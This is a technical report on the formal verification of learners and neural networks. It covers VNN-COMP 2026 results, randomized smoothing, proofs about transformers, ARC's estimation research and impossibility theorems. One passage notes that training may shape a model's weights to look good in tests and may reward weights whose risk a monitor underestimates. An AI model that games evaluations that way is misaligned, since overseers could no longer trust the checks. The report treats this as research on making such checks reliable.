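*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have solutions, and the designer knew which ones in advance, so the networks also test whether verifiers give correct answers.

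NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easy. The competition gives a better idea of what is practical.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

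α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021. It runs branch and bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor. The α refers to tuning the slopes of the lines, as in the example above, and the β to using the information gained from splits. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe a recent addition that discards parts of a case as soon as the bounds rule them out. On some problems about the stability of controllers, it reduced the total running time by more than half.

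In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems. No other tool settled more problems in any set. The time limits are averages for each set.

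| Problem | Parameters | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple controllers in every state | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
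| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

When researchers first verified the collision networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within the two-minute limit.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of its verification problems allow changes to only one pixel, and others to every pixel.

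In most of the image problems, the property to check is that the label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. Other problems are closer to what an engineer might write in a specification. For the aircraft parts, some properties require predicted life to move in one direction as a sensor reading changes, and others require it to stay within a given range for given inputs. The power grid problems limit how badly a network's proposed settings can violate physical constraints. The drone controller problems require stability, but the drone's motion is modeled by a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so a proof covers the real drone only if that imitation is accurate enough.

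SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching helps. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never branches. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. This comparison slightly understates what linear bounds can do, because the designers of several sets had removed the problems provable with such bounds alone.

Training that rewards tight bounds also makes networks easier to verify, but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier trained this way correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% classified correctly and 35.5% proved. Even with 1,000 seconds per image,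 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts on six such networks ran out of time.

### Verifiers make mistakes too

A verifier is a large program, and its soundness proof usually covers the method rather than the code. The organizers penalized 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, had 955 penalized answers. Vibecheck had none, which is impressive for code written mostly by a language model but doesn't prove that the code is correct.

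Some wrong answers come from unsound methods. SobolBox samples many inputs and tries to push the output towards its extremes. If the outputs it finds stay within the limits, it reports that the claim holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the 21 image-generation problems, SobolBox earned 190 points for correct answers and lost 300 for two wrong ones.

Errors are much easier to detect when a tool claims to have found a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on it. Rounding complicates even this check. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could fall outside the input limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the limits. If the network's output violated the claim only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still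 got its points, but the organizers did not treat a rival's proof as wrong.

When a tool claims that no counterexample exists, people usually have to trust it. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring such tools to output a proof as well. A small, separate program could then check the proof, as Lean's kernel does for proofs of theorems.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyze the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. It can protect a prediction against changes to the test input in the same way it protects against changes to the training data. The smoothed classifier runs the network repeatedly on the input, adding new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel each time, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

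Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an image gets the label "stop sign". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that if somebody moves the image by a distance r, this probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and r is the ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel value as a coordinate. The worst case is a network that separates "stop sign" from everything else along a flat boundary, with the movement straight towards it. The probability stays above one half, and the label stays the same, as long as

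r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Suppose the network calls 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies a stop sign. Then p is at least 0.989, with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the certified distance is about 1.1. This covers changing one colour value from fully dark to fully bright. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, the same distance changes each value by less than one brightness level.

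The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the estimate of p too high, in which case the certificate may be false. A team that certifies 10,000 images should expect at most about ten false certificates. The 0.1% limit holds for every image, including one an attacker picked, as long as the attacker can't influence the noise. More samples can reduce the risk but never remove it. They also have a limited effect on the certified distance, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

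The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each prediction, and it's only accurate if the network classifies noisy inputs well. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labeled 49% of test images correctly and with a certificate that no change of up to distance 0.5 would alter the label.

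### Every context is an observation record

The networks above map a picture or a few sensor readings to an answer. A language model maps its context, the text it has received so far, to probabilities for the next token. It can also learn from that text without any change to its weights. If somebody types in the 98-day pump log as zeros and ones, the model returns a probability that the next symbol is a one, and it returns a different probability for a different log. A trained language model is therefore a learner in the sense of this report, with the context as its observation record, so proving something about every input again means proving something about a learner on every possible observation record.

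For example, one could ask whether the model approximates Laplace's rule:

for every log of 98 zeros and ones, |M(log) − (k + 1)/100| ≤ 0.01

There are 2^98 such logs. Proving the result for the rule itself took only 99 cases, because the formula depends only on the number of ones. A language model processes the symbols in order, and three failures in the last three days may affect its forecast more than three failures in the first month. To reduce the proof to 99 cases, someone would have to show from the weights that the order hardly affects the forecast.

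Ordinary text allows far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 contexts of 1,000 tokens. A proof could instead cover only the contexts close to a given one, as the certificates over training sets do for neighbouring training sets. Replacing one token in a 1,000-token context gives about 100 million alternatives, and a well-funded team could run the network on all of them. Replacing two gives about 5 × 10^15. Even then, the result would cover only contexts close to the original.

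Verifiers already handle some text indirectly. One competition set concerns questions about whether a chatbot is human, and another concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

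Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products easily become loose. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a is never negative, but a method that treats the two factors as unrelated gives a lower bound of −1.

A competition set designed around this difficulty includes two vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,600 as many as GPT-2 Small. The designers also replaced a standard component, layer normalization, with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

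### Proofs that use how a transformer works

General-purpose verifiers know nothing about how a network solves its task. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by working this out first. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm that a network's weights carry out.)

Researchers trained small transformers to read a list of numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. A computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible lists of four numbers, but there are about 10^18 lists of ten, which is too many to check.

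The trained models use a simple algorithm. An attention head, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use, gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. A proof can use this by grouping together lists that, roughly, share the same largest number, second-largest number and last number. For each group, the proof finds the remaining numbers that would push the model furthest toward a wrong answer. If the model is still right in that worst case, it's right on the whole group. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of the three shared numbers, however long the lists are.

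Adding up the groups that pass gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all possible lists, without sampling. The true accuracy may be higher, since the model can still be right on many lists in a group that fails. This guarantee is weaker than correctness on every list, though the proof does identify groups on which the model is always right.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful description of its algorithm gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no description explains. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1, in case they all have the same sign. In a deep network, such allowances build up from layer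 to layer until the bound is useless.

These are toy models, and the task was simple enough that the researchers knew what algorithm to look for. A language model presumably contains very many algorithms, most of which nobody has described.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One response is to stop asking for a proof and accept the 0.1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to reason from a network's weights to an estimate of how often it will misbehave. Christiano, Neyman and Xu laid the groundwork there in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), which proposes treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate.

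The more recent essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's explanation of why ordinary testing isn't enough. If a model causes a catastrophe in one context out of a million, a test on 10,000 random contexts will miss it 99% of the time. Training may also have shaped the weights to look good in tests. ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, made without ever assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. By the essay's own account, this isn't yet a clear definition.

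Its main example is estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If someone checked 1,000 of them and found that 530 did, a pollster would estimate 53%. The mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, on the assumption that even and odd are equally likely, and is adjusted only for the 1,000 numbers checked. It stays within a few millionths of a percentage point of 50%, which is much closer to the truth. However, it relies on the unproved assumption that different numbers are unrelated, and if that were badly wrong, the estimate could be too.

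For neural networks, ARC passes summary statistics from layer to layer, where a verifier would pass bounds. In the two-neuron network, if x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, their difference z has mean 0 and variance 1/6. Approximating the distribution of z with a bell curve of the same mean and variance gives an average output of 0.326, close to the true average of 1/3. The calculation requires no splitting or sampling.

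But the same bell curve gives a probability of about 1.4% that y exceeds 1, which the earlier proof showed to be impossible. This error is a false alarm, but with another network it could just as well be a missed danger, because a summary that gets the average right can be wrong about rare events. More detailed statistics would help, but the calculation would still not give a guaranteed limit on its error.

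ARC reports an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network, that needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. That accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights aren't random. ARC plans to watch the weights during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and use it to correct the estimate. Watching training may be necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading it learns nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and weights might be scrambled in the same way.

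If this worked, developers could estimate the probability of catastrophic failure and train the model to lower it. The estimator would have to stay accurate even though training would reward any weights whose risk it underestimates. It would also depend on a description of which contexts people actually send, which ARC proposes to learn from data. A disaster in a context that almost never occurs would barely change the estimate, whereas a proof over all 10^5000 contexts would have to rule it out.

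Finding the structure remains an open problem. According to the essay, many of ARC's ideas about it are only partly worked out, and ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

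## What can no proof establish about a learner?

Several theorems show that nobody can prove a learner forecasts the next day correctly on every pump log, and others limit what a verifier can do. All of these theorems depend on assumptions, and some of the theorems rule out much less than people think.

### No free lunch

Suppose there are ten patients, each sick or healthy, and a learner has seen the diagnoses of six. The other four diagnoses can turn out in 2^4 = 16 ways. Whatever the learner predicts for one of these four patients, it is right in eight of the 16 cases and wrong in the other eight. Its error on the four patients, averaged over the 16 cases, is therefore 50%. A careful statistical method and a rule that always answers "healthy" both have this average, and each is wrong about all four patients in one of the 16 cases.

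This is the simplest version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by Wolpert and Schaffer in the 1990s. The average weights all 16 cases equally, which amounts to assuming that a coin flip decides each diagnosis. If that were true, the six known diagnoses would provide no evidence about the others.

Now suppose the disease depends on a protein threshold, as it did for decision stumps. Patients 1 to 10 are in order of increasing protein level. The learner has seen patients 1, 3 and 5, who are sick, and patients 6, 8 and 10, who are healthy. Every stump that fits these six classifies patients 2 and 4 as sick and patients 7 and 9 as healthy. If some stump is correct, the learner makes no mistakes. It still averages 50% over the 16 cases, but 15 of those cases contradict the threshold assumption.

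Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept that no learner that uses only data can be universal, but they reject the common conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. Many standard algorithms take both data and a hypothesis class, and one can prove that such an algorithm does well relative to whichever class it receives. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a justification relative to a model, and adds that no model has an absolute justification.

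Including every possible labelling in the class does not help. Ten patients have 1,024 possible labellings, so the PAC formula with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 requires 139 examples. That many examples almost certainly include every patient who turns up at all often, so the learner has nothing left to generalize to.

### A bad sequence for every predictor

Most of the labellings in the no-free-lunch average have no pattern. One might still hope for a learner that eventually picks up every pattern a computer can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable learner does this, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any program that gives a probability for the next bit after every finite record, and build a sequence as follows:

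1. Run the predictor on the record so far, starting with the empty one.
2. Append whichever bit has the lower probability. If the two are tied, append 0.
3. Repeat forever.

The predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2. If it has to name a bit instead of giving a probability, the same construction makes it wrong at every step. Because the predictor is a program, the construction is too, so the sequence it produces is computable.

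For Laplace's rule, the construction starts with a tie and appends 0. The rule then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the construction appends 1, the less likely bit. After 01 there is another tie, and the steps repeat to produce the simple alternating sequence 010101…. Over 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 696 nats, while a program that predicts the alternation with certainty has zero loss.

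This doesn't contradict the regret bound for Laplace's rule, which compares the rule only with coins of fixed bias. The best such coin for this sequence is a fair one, which loses 693 nats. Laplace's rule loses about 3 nats more, and the bound allows up to 6.9 more.

Adding the alternating program to the mixture would make it do well on 010101…, but the result would be a new predictor with a new bad sequence. If the mixture contained every computable predictor, its total loss would be finite on every computable sequence, by the regret bound. But by Putnam's construction, any computable mixture has infinite loss on some computable sequence. So a mixture over all computable predictors can't itself be computable.

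A program can approximate from below the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to any string, but Sterkenburg shows that it can't do the same for the mixture's forecasts, which are ratios of two such probabilities. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right forecast, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one, and anyone who needs a forecast must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it fails.

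### Predictors that may never answer

Putnam's construction works only against a predictor that makes a forecast at every step. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a predictor, due to Podnieks, that avoids the construction by sometimes making no forecast. All programs are numbered, and given a record of n bits, the predictor runs those numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one of them reproduces the whole record and outputs a further bit, which becomes the forecast.

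A program that has led to one false forecast can never reproduce a later record, so the predictor makes at most about log₂ n false forecasts in the first n bits. If program number 10 generates the data, it enters the search at bit 1,024, and the predictor fails at most about 1,044 times in the first million bits, or 0.1%. The predictor's error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence.

However, if none of the programs reproduces the record, the search never ends, and nobody watching can tell whether it will. A time limit would guarantee an output, but Putnam's construction would then apply again. The predictor is also not a learner in the sense used so far, because it doesn't return an output on every record.

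Belot shows that requiring a predictor to always answer can make it less accurate. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with k zeros and then a 1, and program number k prints the whole sequence. A predictor can make just one mistake on any such sequence by forecasting zeros until the first 1 arrives, counting the zeros, and running the program with that number. But if the data are not self-describing, the program may run forever without printing anything, so this method doesn't always answer. Belot's results imply that no computable predictor that always answers can have a long-run error rate below 50% on every self-describing sequence.

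A computable Bayesian learner can imitate any computable predictor, even one that sometimes gives no answer. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1, and moves away from 1/2 only if the predictor's computation stops. The longer the computation takes, the smaller the move. In Belot's construction, if the computation stops after five steps, the probability becomes 0.500001 when the predicted bit is 1 and 0.499999 when it is 0. Bayesian learners can therefore succeed wherever other programs can, if success only means that the right bit eventually always gets more than half the probability.

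If success means that their confidence approaches certainty, Bayesian learners can do no more than predictors that always answer. Belot also proves that a computable prior that assigns all its probability to computable sequences cannot learn every self-describing sequence, even under the weaker definition of success. A Bayesian who knows that a program generates the data must choose between building that knowledge into the prior and being able to learn more sequences.

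### Powerful predictors are complex

A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. No computable predictor that always answers learns every computable sequence, so a weaker goal is to learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

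The sequence that a predictor always gets wrong is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a short program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. So a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, however much data it has and however fast its computer is.

The predictor needs only slightly more than n bits. It must contain the exact number of programs of at most n bits that print forever, because no general method can compute that number. It runs all these programs until that many have printed enough bits, then forecasts with one that matches the record.

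Legg then asks whether anyone could prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. A program could search all the proofs in a formal system that proves nothing false, and print the first predictor proved to do this. The program consists of a fixed text plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits when n is a million. But any predictor it printed would need a complexity of about a million bits, and the program would be a much shorter description of it. This is a contradiction, so the search never finds such a proof.

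The same argument works for every n above some threshold, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. So there are predictors that learn every sequence a program of up to 1,000 bytes can generate, but we cannot identify one by mathematical proof.

The sequences responsible for this are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 100th symbol, that allows about 10^30 steps. Any sequence that a real computer can keep producing at a reasonable speed is well within this limit, and the proof that the predictor learns such sequences is one paragraph long. The predictor is useless in practice because, on a 100-bit record, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each.

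### Forecasts that never settle

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so Putnam's construction doesn't apply to it. The predictor's main guarantee is that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if a computable source generates the data.

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) bounds how often the forecasts can be far off. Suppose the source is a fair coin with a weight of 1/1,024 in the mixture. Then the predictor gives heads a probability of at least 60% or at most 40% on an expected total of no more than 684 flips, however long the flipping goes on.

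"With probability 1" still allows exceptions. An obvious one is a fair coin that lands heads forever, where the predictor rightly comes to expect heads. The harder case is a sequence that looks random by every test a program could carry out, which mathematicians call Martin-Löf random. Hutter and Muchnik report that two publications had claimed a proof of convergence on all such sequences, and that the proof was wrong. They construct a random sequence on which at least one version of Solomonoff's predictor never settles at 1/2. (There is a version for each choice of universal machine.)

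Hutter and Muchnik build the sequence one bit at a time from a version M of the universal predictor. The next bit is 0 if M gives the string extended with 0 at most the probability a fair coin would, and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below 2^(−n), which guarantees that the sequence is random. Averaging M with a suitable second predictor gives another universal version, and they choose the second predictor so that the predictions of at least one of the two versions never settle on this sequence.

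*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) describes a stronger result by Lattimore and Hutter, that every version fails to converge on some random sequence. Saarinen extends both results from fair coins to any computable source that always gives each outcome at least some fixed positive probability, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

On these sequences, the predictor's total log loss still stays within a constant of the coin's. The regret bound keeps it from being much larger, and the randomness of the sequence keeps it from being much smaller. The predictor gains about as much from bold forecasts that turn out right as it loses from those that turn out wrong. A proof that two predictors have nearly equal total loss on every record therefore does not show that their forecasts become close.

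The exceptional sequences show only that Solomonoff's forecasts can fail to approach the truth on a sequence that looks typical of the source. These sequences have probability zero, so they are no reason to expect trouble in practice. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a predictor outside Solomonoff's family that converges on every random sequence.

### Which data sources allow learning?

Hanneke (2021), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks what learning requires of a data source when the examples need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. The source produces one input after another, and an unknown rule labels them. The learner sees the first n inputs with their labels and is scored by its long-run average loss on all later inputs. The source allows learning if some learner's score approaches zero as n grows, whatever the rule is.

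Hanneke proves that this is possible exactly when the source meets one condition. For every sequence of input sets, each contained in the one before and with no input common to all of them, the expected long-run share of the data that falls in the kth set must shrink to zero as k grows.

A source that produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on violates the condition. Let the kth set contain all numbers from k upwards. No number belongs to every set, yet each set contains all but the first k − 1 numbers the source produces. The no-free-lunch problem arises again here, because the rule could be anything and labels for the first million numbers give a learner no information about the rest.

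By contrast, suppose a pump runs in mode A for one day, mode B for two, mode A for four, and so on, doubling each time. The share of days in mode A never settles, so the usual statistical assumptions fail. But the learner has only two inputs to label, and it has seen both by the second day.

Hanneke also constructs a single learner that succeeds on every source that allows learning. It has to keep adjusting to the unlabelled inputs it receives after training. Freezing a model after training makes it much easier to verify, but if the inputs can be arbitrary real numbers, no learner that does this succeeds on all of these sources.

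No test can reliably determine whether a source allows learning, even with endless data. For any test, a source could repeat one old input until the test outputs "learnable", then produce only new inputs until it outputs "not learnable", and so on. If the test ever stops changing its output, the source stays in one phase forever and the output is wrong; otherwise, the test never settles on an answer. Hanneke concludes that the possibility of learning has to remain an assumption.

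### Can one verifier judge every program?

Some theorems concern the verifier instead of the learner. The best known is Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

For example, no algorithm can decide, for every learner, whether it returns a number within 0.01 of Laplace's rule on every record. Given any program Q, one can write a learner that runs Q, ignores the result, and then applies Laplace's rule. This learner returns such a number on every record exactly when Q stops, because it never returns anything if Q runs forever. An algorithm that could decide this for every learner could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible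 in 1936.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular learner. A programmer who implements Laplace's rule has no reason to make the code run an unknown program first, and can write it so that it is easy to prove correct. A verifier may also answer "don't know", or accept only programs in a restricted form, as the verifiers for ReLU networks do.

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves a similar result about hypothesis classes. No algorithm can decide for every class whether it is PAC learnable, and for some classes a given formal system can neither prove nor disprove learnability. The proofs build classes whose learnability depends on whether some program stops or whether some formal system is consistent. The learnability of decision stumps depends on neither question and has a short proof.

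### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In April 2026, Hasan argued in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a more basic limit applies even to checks of individual decisions. An instance x is a string that contains an input, a system's output and a policy, such as keeping a minimum distance from other cars. The central theorem is that in any sound formal system, for all large enough n, no statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is above n" has a proof.

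The proof uses the same kind of search as Legg's. A short program could search for a proof that some string x has no short description, then print x. The program would itself be a short description of x, contradicting what was proved about x.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that, for large enough n, a formal system can't prove of any x that its complexity is above n. It therefore can't prove that claim together with a second one, whether or not the second is about safety.

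For many policies, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance, however complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow, and it is false for these policies. One such policy is "the last bit is 0". Half of all strings comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful. A verifier can certify every one of them by reading the last bit, including those with a complexity of a billion bits. It can't prove that these strings are complex, but it doesn't need to in order to certify that they comply.

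The same goes for any policy that a program can check in finite time. If a car's input is a million bits of camera data and the policy is that its speed never exceeds 50, the verifier only has to read the speed. Hasan recommends that systems attach to each output a proof of compliance that a checker can confirm. This is a sensible design, but it only works for instances that have proofs.

A formal system can't prove every true claim that a learner is correct on all records. Suppose a learner receives a record of length n and runs some program Q for n steps. If Q hasn't stopped by then, the learner returns the answer from Laplace's rule, and otherwise it returns 7. This learner is correct on every record exactly when Q never stops. If a formal system could prove every true claim of this kind, one could decide whether any given Q stops by running Q while searching for a proof that the learner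 is correct, but no method can decide this for every Q.

Engineers who build a learner in order to verify it can leave out Q. They have less control over what training produces, but a trained network that accepts inputs of limited length and precision has only finitely many possible inputs. Every true claim about its outputs therefore has a proof, since listing every case is enough to prove it. Nobody could write out that list for the 10^5000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacle to verifying such a network is the amount of work a proof takes, and Rice's theorem and Kolmogorov complexity add no further obstacle.

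### Close to the truth, or close to a specification

On the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above 1/2, even though its estimate stays as close to the observed frequency as the proof guarantees.

No free lunch, Putnam's argument, Legg's theorems, the convergence failures and Hanneke's condition all limit how well a learner can do on something outside the record, and together they mean that no proof can establish that a learner's output is close to the truth on every record. They don't rule out a proof that its output is close to a computable specification, because a program that computes S(D) for every record D is itself a learner that meets the specification with ε = 0. Rice's theorem and the incompleteness results don't prevent anyone from writing such a program together with its proof, though they mean that no single method can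 verify every correct learner.

A learner can be proved to meet its specification on every record only if the specification is computable, and Solomonoff's predictor is not. Suppose a computable learner stayed within 0.49 of Solomonoff's forecasts on every record. On any computable sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct next bit approaches 1, so the learner's probability for that bit would eventually stay above 1/2. But for any computable learner, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which that probability never rises above 1/2, so no such learner exists. The same argument works for any fixed tolerance below 0.5. A rule that always forecasts 1/2 achieves a tolerance of 0.5.

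## Does approximating the specification make the output reasonable?

A learner can match its specification closely on every record and still return something nobody should rely on. People want outputs that are true, safe or usable, and a proof of approximation covers none of these unless the specification secures them. Call the property they want P. The proof extends to P under one condition:

if, for every record D, every output within ε of S(D) has property P, then L(D) has P for every D

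If every output within ε of S(D) has P, then L(D) has P, because L(D) is one of those outputs. Checking the condition is harder, because showing that S(D) has P isn't enough.

On every log of 98 days, Laplace's rule returns (k + 1)/100, which is within 0.01 of the observed frequency k/98. Suppose P is "if the pump failed on at least half the days, the estimate is above 0.4". On logs that meet this condition, the observed frequency is at least 0.5, so any estimate within 0.01 of it is at least 0.49. Laplace's rule therefore has P, and so does any other learner whose estimates are always within 0.01 of the observed frequency.

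### Three ways the condition can fail

A learner that closely approximates its specification may still give unreasonable output, because the specification itself may be unreasonable. Suppose the specification estimates the probability that a pump fails on a given day as k/n, the number of failures divided by the number of days observed, and the learner uses Laplace's rule, (k+1)/(n+2). After 98 days without a failure, the specification gives 0 and the learner gives 0.01. If the pump fails on day 99, the log loss is infinite for the specification and 4.6 nats for the learner. A closer approximation would therefore be worse, and with ε = 0 the learner would also have to give a failure probability of 0.

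P may also be sensitive to small errors. Suppose an alarm sounds when the estimate reaches 10%. On a log with nine failures, the observed frequency is 9.2%, so the alarm should stay silent, but Laplace's rule gives exactly 10%, so it sounds. For logs of this length, the two disagree only when there are nine failures. A smaller ε wouldn't remove the problem in general, because an estimate and the observed frequency may still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. One remedy is to loosen the requirement so that the alarm must sound at an observed frequency of 11% or more, must stay silent below 9%, and may do either in between. Every learner whose estimate is within 0.01 of the observed frequency then meets the requirement.

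No such margin helps if P depends on the world as well as the record. Suppose P is "the estimate is within 0.15 of the pump's true failure rate". A sensor stuck at zero produces 98 zeros whether the pump fails on 1% of days or on 40%. Laplace's rule returns 0.01 in both cases, which is correct in the first but off by 0.39 in the second.

Proving anything about the true rate requires an assumption about how the world produces records. Suppose the sensor works, and each day is an independent draw with the same failure rate. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency is within 0.138 of the true rate with probability at least 95%, so Laplace's rule is within 0.148. The approximation proof accounts for only 0.01 of that bound, and the rest comes from the assumptions and the small number of days.

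### Choosing an action

People often use a learner's output to decide what to do, and then they care about how good the chosen action is. Let U(a) be the true expected utility of action a, and let V(a) be the learner's estimate. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the truth for every action. If c is the action with the highest estimate and b is the best action, then

U(c) ≥ V(c) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

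The middle step holds because c has the highest estimate, and the other two use the error bound. So the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, and the loss can be that large. For example, if one action is worth 10 and another 8, and the learner estimates both at 9, each estimate is off by 1, but the learner may choose the action worth 2 less.

This makes the alarm example less worrying, since the decision changes only where the two options are nearly equal in value. Suppose servicing the pump costs $10 and a failure costs $100. On the log with nine failures, the expected cost of not servicing is $9.18 under the specification and $10 under Laplace's rule. The learner might therefore service the pump, which under the specification wastes an expected 82 cents.

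A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose there are 1,000 actions. Of these, 999 are worth 0, and the learner estimates them correctly. The last is worth −1,000, but the learner estimates it at +1. The average error is about 1, yet the learner chooses the last action because it has the highest estimate. With N actions and an average error of ε, the loss can be as large as Nε. If each action is a plan made of 20 yes-or-no decisions, N is more than a million.

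Choosing the action with the highest estimate also tends to select overestimates, so errors that are rare among all actions can be common among chosen ones. A PAC guarantee limits only the average error over a distribution of examples, so it can't supply the ε required for the 2ε bound.

### Ranges that are right nine times in ten

Some forecasts give a range instead of a single number. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method whose ranges contain the right answer a chosen share of the time on every sequence of data. Suppose a model predicts the pump's temperature each day, and its users want the range to miss on 10% of days. The method works as follows:

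1. Keep a number α, starting at 0.1.
2. Look at the model's past errors, and find the distance that a share 1 − α of them stay within. The range is everything within that distance of today's prediction. If α is below 0, the range contains every temperature. If α is above 1, it contains none.
3. Once the true temperature is known, add 0.1γ to α if the range contained it, and subtract 0.9γ if it didn't. The step size γ is a positive number fixed in advance.

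A miss therefore widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly.

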